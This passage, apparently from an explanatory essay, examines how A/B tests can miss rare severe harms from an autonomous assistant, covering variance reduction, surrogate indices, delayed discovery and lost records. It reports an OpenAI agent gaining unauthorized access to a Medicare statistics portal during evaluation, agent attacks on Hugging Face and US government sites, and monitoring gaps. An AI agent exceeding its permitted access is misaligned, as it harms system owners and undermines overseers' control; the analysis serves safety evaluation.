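One popular method reduces the variance without touching the extremes. It is called CUPED, short for "controlled experiments using pre-experiment data", and it subtracts the part of each user's outcome that their earlier behaviour predicts. If Y is a user's outcome during the test and X is the same measure from before it, the adjusted outcome is

Y* = Y − θ(X − X̄), with θ = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X)

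where X̄ is the average of X over all users. Randomization makes X the same on average in both arms, so subtracting it doesn't change the expected difference between them. The variance falls to

Var(Y*) = (1 − ρ²) × Var(Y)

where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. In the Facebook tests, Liou and Taylor found that CUPED reduced the variance by 37%, more than twice as much as their own weights did.

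Suppose the value users get from the assistant has the same spread before and during the test, and the two periods have a correlation of 0.7, so θ is also 0.7. Without a severe loss, CUPED lowers the standard error from 32 cents to 23, and the $2 gain becomes more significant. If a user who was $100 above average before the test then loses $500,000, the adjustment turns −$500,000 into −$500,070. CUPED keeps the loss, so the estimate is still about −$8. But the standard error also stays at about $10, because the earlier data didn't predict the loss.

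Users' histories couldn't have helped, because before the test the assistant asked for approval and so never overwrote a file unasked. Better data on users would hardly help either. If the company knew that all severe failures would strike a particular tenth of its users, the ones with irreplaceable files, it could predict an average loss of $50 for each of them and zero for everyone else. But this would explain less than 0.01% of the variance in the treatment arm, because nearly all of it comes from which users within that tenth suffer a failure.

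So CUPED makes the estimate of the everyday gain more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the disaster. Charette and Boudreault similarly conclude that some ordinary heavy-tailed metrics are so skewed that even a massive reduction in variance leaves the required sample impractically large.

### Modelling the tail instead of cutting it

Another approach keeps the extreme values and uses them to estimate how often even larger ones occur. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (Taddy, Lopes and Gardner, 2016) develops this approach using data from 174 groups of eBay users, each with 1 million to 30 million people. In a typical group, fewer than 0.05% of users spent more than $2,000 in a week, but they accounted for 20% of all spending. In two-thirds of the groups, the tail was so heavy that the fitted model had infinite variance, which makes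 the usual standard error unreliable at any sample size.

Their method averages the data as they are up to a threshold u, such as $2,000. Above it, they fit a curve called a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a value exceeds the threshold by more than v is

(1 + ξv/s)^(−1/ξ)

Here s sets the scale, and the tail index ξ sets how slowly values become rarer as they get larger. The average excess over the threshold u is s/(1 − ξ), so the estimate of the overall mean uses u + s/(1 − ξ) for every user above the threshold instead of the extreme amounts observed in the sample.

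A company could fit such a curve to its losses to get some idea of how often to expect disasters it hasn't yet had. With a threshold of $2,000, a scale of $1,000 and a tail index of 0.5, one in 62,500 of the losses above the threshold would exceed $500,000. With an index of 0.7, it would be about one in 4,300. An error of 0.2 in the index therefore changes the estimated frequency of these disasters about fifteenfold, and a test with only a few large losses can't determine the index precisely.

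Taddy and colleagues reduce this uncertainty by borrowing information about the tail from a larger set of past data. They justify this by saying they believe small changes to eBay's website have a negligible effect on whether someone makes a very large purchase. That is plausible for a website, but for the assistant it would assume away the problem, because the tail is what the change affects.

Estimating extreme losses from the curve also requires data on moderate ones. If the assistant sometimes destroys $3,000 of work, and occasionally $30,000, those losses help predict how often it will destroy $500,000. In the worked example, everyday outcomes stop at a couple of hundred dollars and the next possible loss is half a million. A curve fitted to a test without a disaster would therefore imply that disasters practically never happen. Wang and Burke praise the method's accuracy, but say that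 the computing it requires was a major concern at eBay, which runs thousands of tests a year.

### Reporting capped and uncapped results together

A company can compare adjusted results with raw ones. At ShareChat, Pokharna and colleagues group users by past spending and combine the groups' results into an adjusted metric. They describe this metric as relatively insensitive to effects confined to the heaviest spenders, so they show the people running each test both the raw and the adjusted results. If the two point in opposite directions, they treat this as a sign that the effect may lie in the tail. They accept the adjusted metric alone for low-risk ranking changes, but require high-risk launches to be confirmed over a longer period. Liou and Taylor also advise comparing weighted with unweighted estimates.

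This practice would help the assistant's company whenever a severe loss occurs in its test. The capped estimate would be +$2 and the uncapped one −$8 or lower. Neither would show significant harm, but a gap of $10 per user is hard to miss, and somebody could check the user's record to see whether the loss was a logging error or a destroyed archive. In the 61% of tests without a severe loss, both estimates would be about +$2.

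## Does a two-week test predict harm that comes later?

In the tests described so far, the assistant's severe failures show up in the metric before the two weeks are over. Many real losses would surface later. If the assistant overwrites the only copy of a signed contract in March, the contract's owner may not notice until a dispute in September, months after the company made its decision.

Suppose owners discover a lost file after 26 weeks on average, with the same chance of discovery in every week until then. Only about 4% of the severe failures that happen during the test will come to light before it ends. The treatment arm still suffers half a failure on average, but the company knows of only 0.02, so it launches the harmful version in about 98% of tests instead of 61%. (That assumes every loss is recorded eventually, and some never are.)

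Longer tests would catch more of these losses, and some companies run them. *Evaluating for the long term*, a report from a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that at least seven platforms test some individual features for three months or more. Airbnb's tests of pricing algorithms typically last four months, and Facebook tested a change to notifications for over a year. But long tests are expensive to maintain, and they withhold a possible improvement from the control group throughout. The experts agreed that platforms care most about results over quarters or years and can't run typical tests long enough to see them. Instead, companies measure something early and use it to predict the long-term results.

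### Predicting a later outcome from early measures

A surrogate is a short-term measure used in place of a later outcome. Cancer researchers use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, and a streaming service might use viewing time in the first two weeks as a surrogate for whether people keep their subscriptions.

One early measure seldom captures everything that matters later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several of them into a single prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. The experiment records each person's arm and short-term measures, but the later outcome hasn't happened yet. Past data supply the missing link, because they contain both the short-term measures and the later outcomes of other people. From the past data, an analyst fits a model that predicts the later outcome Y from the short-term measures S and from traits X that the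 treatment can't have changed:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This prediction is the surrogate index. The analyst calculates it for everyone in the experiment, and the estimated long-term effect is the treatment arm's average minus the control arm's.

A school district might want to know whether smaller classes will raise its graduation rate. It might find in past data that the graduation rate is 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2, then years before the students graduate, the index predicts a rise of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 percentage points in the graduation rate.

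Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training programme with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to estimate how early outcomes relate to later ones. With six quarters of data, their estimate was close to the programme's actual long-term effect on employment in Riverside, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the estimate based on the long-term results.

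The method relies on three assumptions. In the table, W is the arm, Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's later outcomes with and without the treatment (likewise for S), P indicates whether someone belongs to the experiment or to the past data, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden confounding of the treatment | Among people with the same traits, nothing that affects their outcomes also decides their arm | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) given X, in the experiment |
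| Surrogacy | Once the short-term measures are known, the arm says nothing more about the later outcome | W ⊥ Y given S and X, in the experiment |
| Comparability | The same short-term measures predict the same later outcomes in the past data and in the experiment | P ⊥ Y given S and X |

Comparability also requires that every combination of measures and traits found in the experiment can occur in the past data, because otherwise the model's predictions for the missing combinations would be guesses.

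Random assignment guarantees the first assumption in an A/B test, but not the other two. Surrogacy is a particular problem because it can't be tested with these two data sets, which include nobody whose arm and later outcome are both known.

Surrogacy can also fail when a hidden trait affects both the early measure and the later outcome. Imagine two subscribers who each watch ten hours a week. One, in the control arm, watches out of enthusiasm. The other, in the treatment arm, would watch six hours if the new version didn't start the next episode automatically. The index gives them the same prediction, although the enthusiast is more likely to stay. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) shows that such a trait violates both surrogacy and comparability.

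### How a surrogate can point the wrong way

A surrogate can be misleading about the direction of an effect as well as its size. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the surrogate paradox this way: a treatment improves the surrogate, and the surrogate is associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment worsens the outcome. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger: whether the treatment could harm people by a route that bypasses the surrogate, whether the link between surrogate and outcome could come from confounding, and whether the treatment could move the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it.

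Uneven effects of that last kind are the easiest to show with numbers. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes a streaming service making a change that greatly increases viewing among people who would never cancel and slightly reduces it among people who might. Here is how that could look for 1,000 subscribers, using invented figures.

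| | Settled subscribers | Wavering subscribers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Change in weekly viewing per person | +60 minutes | −30 minutes | +42 minutes |
| Change in the chance of staying | 0 | −10 points | −2 points |
| Subscribers gained or lost | 0 | −20 | −20 |

If people who watched an extra hour a week were 2 percentage points more likely to keep subscribing in the past, an index based on viewing predicts 14 extra subscribers, but the service actually loses 20.

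In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) built 30 simulated tests from a short-video platform's data. In 68% of the user segments, the early measure moved in the opposite direction from the overall long-term effect. The early measure still led to the right launch decision in 29 of the 30 tests, but it favored launching all 30 changes, and 29 of them were good. The simulation therefore provides little evidence of how well an early measure works when changes are harmful.

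Confounding can also reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Bibaut and colleagues point out that people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so the effect of free time is mistaken for an effect of viewing. The same problem could arise with the assistant if careful users, who keep backups, give it more work and lose fewer files. The company's records would then show smaller losses among heavy users, but a careless user persuaded to delegate more would still have no backups and could lose more files.

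Direct effects matter most for autonomous actions. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. If a company's past ads were informative, people who clicked on them often bought the product. A clickbait ad gets more clicks but doesn't make anyone want the product, so an index based on clicks alone predicts too many sales. They recommend using several surrogates, such as clicks and time spent on the website, to reduce the bias.

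For the assistant, the obvious surrogate is the number of finished jobs. Under the version that asks for approval, the user had a chance to check every finished job, but the count for the version that doesn't ask includes the job that deleted the contract. The same count therefore means something different in the two arms, and the new version produces more finished jobs. Hung and Chen note that data of this kind cannot identify a direct effect, because the arm and the later outcome never appear together. Their own method uses further measurements to correct for hidden traits, but it still has to assume that no direct effect exists.

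### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

The best-known case comes from cardiology. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats have a higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors had reason to hope the drugs would also prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients to see whether the extra beats subsided. They then randomly assigned either an active drug or a placebo to the 1,727 patients who had responded, so everyone in the comparison had already improved on the surrogate.

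Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients who took encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 who took a matching placebo (3.0%). Thirty-three patients on the drugs died of arrhythmia or had a non-fatal cardiac arrest, compared with 9 on placebo. The drugs had calmed minor disturbances of the heart's rhythm but made deadly ones more common. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

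A direct effect on the heart is the obvious explanation, since a drug can disturb the heart in ways unrelated to the extra beats, but the trial didn't establish the mechanism. Doctors may then have overgeneralized from the result. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they applied it to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial hadn't studied. Evidence of harm, like evidence of safety, may not apply to patients who differ from those in the trial.

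CAST could expose the mistake with fewer than 1,500 patients because death wasn't rare among them. Its preliminary comparison included 78 deaths. The assistant's test would need 7.8 million treated users to produce that many severe failures in two weeks.

### How often do online tests change direction?

CAST is famous partly because its result was shocking, and the record of online tests is much less dramatic. In the most direct check, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) re-examined 200 tests of Netflix's personalization algorithms, with 1,098 treatment arms. They used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict each arm's effect on that same outcome over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured 63-day effect.

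They report that the two readings led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but their other figures imply slightly less agreement. The prediction found no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms and the direct measurement in about 79%, so the two must have disagreed in at least about 7.5%. Most of the agreement comes from arms where neither reading found a significant effect. Labeling every arm "not significant" would have matched the direct measurement about 79% of the time.

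Of the arms that Netflix would have launched based on the 14-day prediction, 79% also showed a significant gain over 63 days, and none showed significant harm. Launching on that prediction would have missed 35% of the arms that had a significant gain over 63 days.

Zhang and colleagues think this trade-off is worthwhile. A team would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the gains it misses, and switching from two-month tests could let it run up to four times as many. The argument assumes that the effects of different changes add up and that the extra ideas are as good as the old ones. It also suits a business where mistakes are small. If one bad launch can destroy more value than dozens of good ones create, counting the good changes the prediction finds is not enough.

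The 63-day reading isn't fully independent of the prediction, because it includes the 14 days that the prediction uses. It would also be a poor standard for checking predictions of a rare harm. If the assistant's failures occurred at a steady rate, a 63-day test would average 2.25 failures among its 50,000 treated users, and only about 3% of such tests would reach the six that the exact test requires. The 14-day and 63-day readings could therefore agree even though both missed the harm.

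The platforms at the 2026 workshop had broadly the same experience as Netflix. Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign, and that published research exaggerates reversals because they make better stories. *Evaluating for the long term* also cites a 2012 paper in which Microsoft's experimenters couldn't find any test whose result had gone from significant in one direction to significant in the other.

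The participants did name exceptions, including pricing tests, games that push players hard to spend money, and changes to the quality of content. Facebook, for example, kept a random group of users on a ranking system with fewer safeguards against clickbait and other low-quality material. After one month, these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts and ads. After two years, they were less active than other users.

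YouTube saw the same pattern in reverse when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was above that of the comparison group. A team that based launch decisions on two-week results would have kept the clickbait in both cases.

Teams end obviously bad treatments early, so platforms have less data for checking predictions of long-term losses than predictions of long-term gains. They have to assume that early measures predict both equally well. The participants also said that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce, and that companies reserve long tests for their most important changes.

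A larger objection concerns changes that stay in place. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* observes that earlier studies often used surrogates to estimate the long-term effects of short-term treatments. The later effects of a job-training course may well pass through the skills and jobs that people have when it ends, whereas a product change continues to affect outcomes after the test. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) checked the assumptions behind surrogates in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, comparing results at 20 and 55 days. If surrogacy and comparability both held and the relationships were linear, treatment effects would follow the same trend over time as ordinary outcomes. They rejected this hypothesis, with a p-value of about 0.00002. That doesn't mean the effects changed sign, but a model trained on ordinary outcomes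 can misjudge how an effect will grow or fade.

### Does the reassurance extend to autonomous actions?

None of these studies tested AI agents. The workshop's standard problem was using a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how many people would be active six months after a change to a ranking algorithm. Nearly every user supplies some information about engagement, which isn't true of severe failures.

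The participants also said that an outcome's early value can be a poor guide to its later value, for example when the outcome consists of infrequent, one-time events, or when a product is new or radically changed. An assistant that starts deleting files without asking fits this description well.

In principle, a surrogate index could help the assistant's company more than almost anything else. Suppose the company had reliable past data showing that one in 100,000 users of an assistant that acts without approval eventually loses $500,000. The index would subtract $5 from the predicted value of every treated user, even if no disaster occurred during the test. The estimate would be about −$3, and if the standard error stayed near 32 cents, the harm would be obvious with the original 100,000 users. The index could also account for losses that owners discover months later.

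But the model has to estimate the $5 from past data. To estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 20% of that rate, the data must contain about 25 severe failures, which requires about 2.5 million users whose assistant acted without approval for two weeks. The index therefore still depends on observed failures, but in the company's past data instead of the test, and there are none in that data if this is the first version to act without approval.

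The company can still fit a model to its data from the version that asks for approval. The model will predict a gain of about $2 per user with a small standard error, because no user in those data lost an archive to an unapproved deletion. This result resembles the capped estimate, even though the company capped no values. The workshop participants warned about this false precision. The intervals around a surrogate index can be much narrower than those around a directly measured long-term effect, and they leave out error from wrong assumptions.

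More data of the usual kind wouldn't fix this. Bibaut and colleagues show how a company can use many past experiments, instead of ordinary user records, to remove the influence of hidden traits such as free time. Their method can also allow for an effect that bypasses the main surrogates, provided some other short-term measure tracks it. Participants at the workshop generally preferred indices learned from experiments, but few platforms have enough long-running ones, and an index learned from notification tests can mislead badly in a test of ranking. The assistant's company may have run hundreds of tests on menus and fonts. Since none of them led to an overwritten archive, they can't show which early measure would predict one. (Near misses might, if somebody had worked out how often they turn into disasters.)

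Athey and colleagues propose building a library of surrogate indices as researchers find which early measures match the long-term results of similar programmes. That seems sensible for job training, where governments run many comparable schemes and eventually learn the results. For severe failures of autonomous assistants, each entry would need a set of past disasters and a record of what the company could have measured beforehand.

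### Gains that fade and gains that grow

Even the everyday effect of a change can differ between its second week and its second month. People may click on a button because it is new, then lose interest, or they may need several weeks to learn what a feature can do. These changes in the size of an effect are called novelty effects, and they can make a short test too optimistic or too pessimistic.

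At Pinterest, a badging feature raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after its test began, but the increase later shrank to 2.5%. A YouTube test that made recommendations more varied increased the number of people who watched at least one video a day, and that effect was still growing after four months. *Evaluating for the long term* reports broad agreement that novelty effects are common, but no agreement on how often they would change a decision.

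They could easily change the decision about the assistant, because its net effect combines a common gain with a rare loss, and one can change without the other. Suppose a safer version causes one severe failure per 500,000 users every two weeks. The expected loss is $1 per user, and the everyday gain is $2 at first, so the true effect is +$1. If the gain then shrinks as much as Pinterest's did, it falls to about 71 cents. The expected loss is still $1, so the net effect becomes negative, at −29 cents, even though neither the gain nor the loss has changed sign.

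One platform at the workshop ignores the first few days of data to avoid novelty effects. This helps if the novelty wears off within days, but not if the gain fades over months. It also discards any severe failure from those days, which is a drawback when the harm is rare.

### When users become less careful

An assistant's risk depends on its users as well as its software. People who let it act without approval can still decide which folders it may access, read its reports afterwards and keep backups. They may be strict at first. For example, a cautious user might start by giving it access only to old holiday photos, see that nothing goes wrong, and give it access to the company archive three months later.

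People can easily trust a system more than the evidence justifies. Fifty jobs without a problem feel like strong evidence that it is safe, but by the rule of three they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6% per job.

Suppose the worked example's rate of one severe failure per 100,000 users applies only after people trust the assistant. In the first two weeks, they keep it away from most of their important files, and the rate is one in 500,000. The rate then rises in equal steps for six months and levels off. The everyday gain stays at $2 per user every two weeks.

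| Weeks since the change | Expected loss per user in those two weeks | Net effect in those two weeks | Running total per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | $1 | +$1 | +$1 |
| 7–8 | $2 | $0 | +$2 |
| 13–14 | $3 | −$1 | $0 |
| 25–26 | $5 | −$3 | −$13 |
| 51–52 | $5 | −$3 | −$52 |

About 90% of two-week tests would contain no severe failure among the 50,000 treated users. But a bigger test wouldn't help here, because the true effect during those two weeks is a gain of $1. With unlimited users, the company would measure that gain exactly and still launch. Even a three-month test would show a small total gain.

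With enough users, the company could compare early weeks with later ones and see the failure rate rising. However, detecting even a doubling between two equally long periods takes about 71 failures, the same number as between two arms. A year-long test would avoid the need to extrapolate, and *Evaluating for the long term* concludes that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. It also notes that the product often changes during a long experiment because companies keep updating it. If the assistant's company replaced the underlying model twice during the year, the result would describe a mixture of three versions.

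Experience can reduce the risk too. Users may learn to give clearer instructions, back up their files and avoid jobs the assistant handles badly. If the failure rate fell from one in 100,000 to one in 500,000, the rate in the early weeks would overstate the later risk.

The control arm can change as well. In the worked example, the approval step catches every disaster. Suppose that over time users come to approve the lists unread and let through 60% of the disastrous deletions. Control users then lose an average of $3 each. Removing the approval step adds only $2 to that loss, and the everyday gain offsets the $2. If users let through more than 60%, the autonomous version comes out ahead. This is a serious argument for autonomy, but it slightly overstates the case, because people who approve lists unread spend less time on them, so removing the step saves less time.

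A two-week test also overrepresents frequent users. Someone who opens the assistant twice a year probably won't appear in it. Frequent users have had more time to grow careless, but also more practice at spotting bad lists, so it isn't clear which way this biases the result.

The company can learn something about later risk without waiting for disasters, because users' habits are common enough to measure. It could record how many users open the list of completed actions, how quickly control users approve a list, and how many folders treated users allow the assistant to change. With 50,000 people in each arm, a large shift in any of these would be clear within two or three months. If the share of important folders open to the assistant had doubled by then, the company would have good reason to think that the first two weeks understated the risk, even if nobody had lost a file yet.

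## Which consequences of an agent's actions never reach the data?

Suppose the new version of an assistant deletes a user's only copy of a signed contract during the test. The loss counts against that version only if the user notices it before the test ends, the company records it, and an analyst connects the record to the right user, experiment arm and action. If any of these steps fails, the results look the same as if the contract had never been deleted.

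### From a deleted file to a row in the results

A website can record most of what its A/B tests measure because the clicks and purchases happen on the site. An assistant that acts in outside systems also has effects its maker can't observe.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | The assistant reports that it has finished, and nobody checks the folder |
| They notice it before the test ends | The owner doesn't need the contract until a dispute six months later |
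| The product records it | The assistant changed a client's database, and only the client can read that database's logs |
| An analyst links the record to the right user, arm and action | The assistant used its user's login, so the database's log names the user |

If p is the true rate of severe failures, the rate in the company's data is

recorded rate = p × a × b × c × d

where a, b, c and d are the shares of failures that get through the four steps. Each share refers only to the failures that got through the steps before it.

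Suppose an agent causes one severe failure per 100,000 users, and people eventually notice 80% of these failures, half of those during the test. Suppose also that the company's systems record half of the failures noticed during the test, and analysts attribute half of the recorded failures correctly. Then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, so one severe failure in ten reaches the results, and the recorded rate is one per million users.

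As in the earlier case of incomplete logs, the exact test then requires 7.9 million users per arm. In the company's actual test, the 50,000 treated users produce an average of 0.05 recorded failures. About 95% of such tests record none, and when that happens the company launches the harmful version. If a share q of failures reaches the data and n users have no recorded failure, the rule of three's upper limit for the true rate rises from 3/n to 3/(nq). For this test, the limit rises from 6 to 60 in 100,000.

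A bigger test can make up for missing records in a guardrail that counts failures, but not in the dollar metric. That metric includes all of the everyday gain but only a tenth of the severe losses, so the recorded effect averages $2 − $0.50 = +$1.50 per user. With enough users, the company would measure this $1.50 precisely and launch a change whose true effect is −$3. The recorded effect is negative only if more than 40% of severe failures reach the data. In this example, even perfect recording and attribution would raise the share to only 40%, because a fifth of the failures go unnoticed and half of the rest are discovered too late.

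These shares are invented, and 80% may be too low for the worst failures. Few people would fail to notice losing $500,000, though they might never notice a missing holiday photo. But even an obvious loss may not reach the data. The owner of a destroyed archive may hire a lawyer, whose letter goes to the company's legal department and never reaches the team running the test. The loss may also come to light late. With the average delay of 26 weeks assumed earlier, only one severe failure in 125 reaches the results.

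### When one arm loses more records than the other

If both arms lose the same share of their failures, the recorded rates keep their ratio. A harm that is three times as common in the treatment arm still looks three times as common, although the company needs more users to see it. If the arms lose different shares, the comparison itself is biased:

recorded ratio = true ratio × q_T / q_C

where q_T and q_C are the shares of failures that reach the data in the treatment and control arms.

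Suppose severe failures affect 3 in 100,000 users when the agent acts without approval (the treatment arm) and 1 in 100,000 when it needs approval (the control arm). If the company records a tenth of the failures in the treatment arm but half of those in the control arm, the recorded rates are 0.3 and 0.5 per 100,000, and the more dangerous version appears to cause 40% fewer failures. Adding users makes this wrong result more likely to be statistically significant. With about 16 million users per arm, the test has 80% power to find the dangerous version significantly safer.

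The approval step could easily cause such a difference, because it creates a record. The control version stores the list of 300 files, the time the user saw it and the files they removed from it. If the contract disappears anyway, the company's support staff can find the list and the click that approved it. The version that acts without asking may store only a message that it has deleted 300 files.

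Approval also produces records of mistakes that did no harm. When a control user removes the contract from the deletion list, the product can log a rejected deletion. If the assistant makes the same mistake in the treatment arm, it deletes the contract and no rejection is logged. A guardrail metric that counts rejected deletions would therefore fall to zero in the treatment arm, which would look like a large improvement. A fairer measure would apply the same check to both arms, such as comparing a sample of folders before and after each job.

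Records can also go missing for technical reasons. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes two cases at Microsoft involving telemetry, the usage data a program sends to its maker. In one, Skype tested a new way to deliver notifications to its iPhone app. The team expected some effect on messages and none on calls, but several call measures changed strongly while closely related ones barely changed.

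The app stored most records on the phone, sent them in batches over wifi, and discarded the oldest ones when the storage filled up. In the treatment arm, each notification kept the app awake for a few extra seconds, giving it more time to send a batch, so that arm lost fewer records. This made every metric that relied on the app's own records invalid, while metrics from Skype's servers remained valid. The mix of valid and invalid metrics produced the puzzling pattern.

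In the other case, the treatment version of the news site MSN.com opened links in a new browser tab. The original page stayed open, so its code had more time to report each click. Fewer clicks went unrecorded in the treatment than in the control, and this difference invalidated all click-based metrics.

An unattended assistant could lose more or fewer records than the version that asks. It might keep the app open longer and so deliver more of its error reports, which would make it look worse by comparison. Or a long job might fill the phone's storage with routine entries and push out the one about the contract.

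Dmitriev and colleagues recommend tracking the loss rate for every type of record that a metric uses. The better method is to compare the app's records with matching ones on the server, which loses almost no records. The other is to number the records and look for gaps. Both methods can detect records that were created and then lost. But if nobody noticed that the contract was missing, no record of the harm was ever created, so the numbering has no gap.

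### Harmed users who leave

People who lose important files may stop using the assistant, and their experience may then be missing from the data. Suppose a test has 1,000 users in each arm and ends with a survey asking for a score from 1 to 10. Control users give an average of 7.0. In the treatment arm, 950 users are happy and would average 7.2, while 50 have lost files and would each give 1. The average over all treated users would be 6.89, slightly below the control arm's. But if 40 of the users who lost files leave before the survey, the remaining 960 average 7.14, and the new version appears better.

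In a Bing test, movement between groups created an apparent gain. The team split users into those who had seen a certain kind of extra link in their search results and those who had not. Both groups appeared to visit Bing more often under the new version, although there was no significant change overall. The new version showed the links to fewer people, so some users moved from the first group to the second. They were less active than the first group's average but more active than the second's, so their move raised both averages. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a treatment must not affect the condition that defines a group. An analysis limited to users who are still active breaks this rule whenever a harmful change drives people away.

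Comparing the number of users in the two arms can reveal such problems. Microsoft treats an unexpected ratio, called a sample ratio mismatch, as a sign of selection bias that usually invalidates a test. But the check only works when many users are missing. In the survey example, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 1,000 against 960 more than a third of the time. With 50,000 users in each arm, about 620 would have to disappear from one of them for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the check would not detect the loss of one person who left after losing an archive.

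The company can avoid part of the bias by averaging over every user it assigned, including those who left, and by counting departures as an outcome. This works for measures such as visits, because a user who leaves makes zero visits, but not for the assistant's dollar metric, where a departed user who lost $500,000 would count as zero unless somebody recorded the loss.

Bot filters can remove real users from the data even while those users are still using the product. MSN.com once increased the number of slides in a picture gallery from 12 to 16, and engagement seemed to fall. The new version had made some people so active that the site's software wrongly classified them as bots and excluded them. After the team adjusted the filter, the same test showed a big increase in engagement. An assistant that deletes 300 files in a few seconds behaves much more like a bot than a person browsing pictures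 does. If a filter excludes users with unusually many actions, it may remove the people whose assistants do the most unsupervised work.

### Which user, and which program?

In principle, if the company could count every important file that users lost for any reason, an excess in the treatment arm would suggest that the new version was responsible, even if the cause of each loss were unknown. But disk failures and human mistakes add a lot of noise. Suppose they cause one user in 1,000 to lose an important file in any two weeks. Detecting one additional such user per 100,000 then takes almost 160 million users per arm, about 200 times as many as when the company knows which losses the assistant caused.

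That can be hard to find out. An assistant that works through its user's account leaves the same traces in an outside system as the user would. The owner of the missing contract may blame a colleague, file-syncing software, or their own carelessness. The research lab Transluce had similar trouble when it investigated AI agents' activity on US government websites. It couldn't clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI, according to WBOI's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026).

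An analyst can also assign a loss to the wrong arm, which distorts the comparison more than leaving it out. Suppose a treated user's assistant deletes a file from a shared folder, and a colleague in the control arm reports it missing. If the company assigns losses to whoever reports them, it will count some of the new version's harm as the old version's. If three in ten failures are recorded in the wrong arm, the required sample rises from 790,000 to about 4.9 million users per arm. If half are, the difference between the arms disappears, and a larger sample can't recover it.

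### Twelve weeks from breach to notice

A 2026 breach of an Australian government website shows how long it can take to discover what an agent has done in someone else's system. The breach happened during OpenAI's internal evaluation of an unreleased model, not an A/B test. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and opened non-public files (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

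This happened on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a more detailed timeline based on government documents. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, found the email almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness in its system on 15 September.

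A two-week test that started on the day of the breach would have ended on 2 July, before OpenAI began the review that found it. OpenAI started that review in response to its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face later that month. The agency might never have noticed the breach by itself. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

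OpenAI knew for about four of the twelve weeks. The company attributed these four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company that waits for certainty before recording a failure would cause the same kind of delay in a test.

The case is evidence about delay rather than severity, because the government called the impact relatively minor and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. It also doesn't show how long discovery usually takes, since people can only date breaches that are eventually found.

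Better monitoring can shorten the delay. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now watches models in real time during training and testing, with an alarm for unintended internet use. This allowed OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Such an alarm suits breaches of a clear boundary, but the assistant that deleted the contract had permission to delete files in that folder, so it crossed no boundary that could trigger one.

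### What a complete log adds

OpenAI could find the June breach in August because it had kept records of what its agents did. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends recording an agent's whole trajectory, including its reasoning, the actions it proposed and took, and what it observed afterwards. If each entry also includes the user and the arm, the company can learn what the assistant deleted without relying on complaints, and can trace a complaint to a particular job.

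They advise keeping these logs for at least as long as the rollout lasts. That may be too short for delayed harm. OpenAI's own review goes back to November 2025.

Even a perfect log can't add failures to a treatment arm that contains only half a severe failure on average. The company also has to recognize the failures that do occur. Deciding whether observed behaviour was correct is what software testers call the oracle problem. The log records that the assistant successfully deleted a file named "draft", but not whether the file was the only signed copy.

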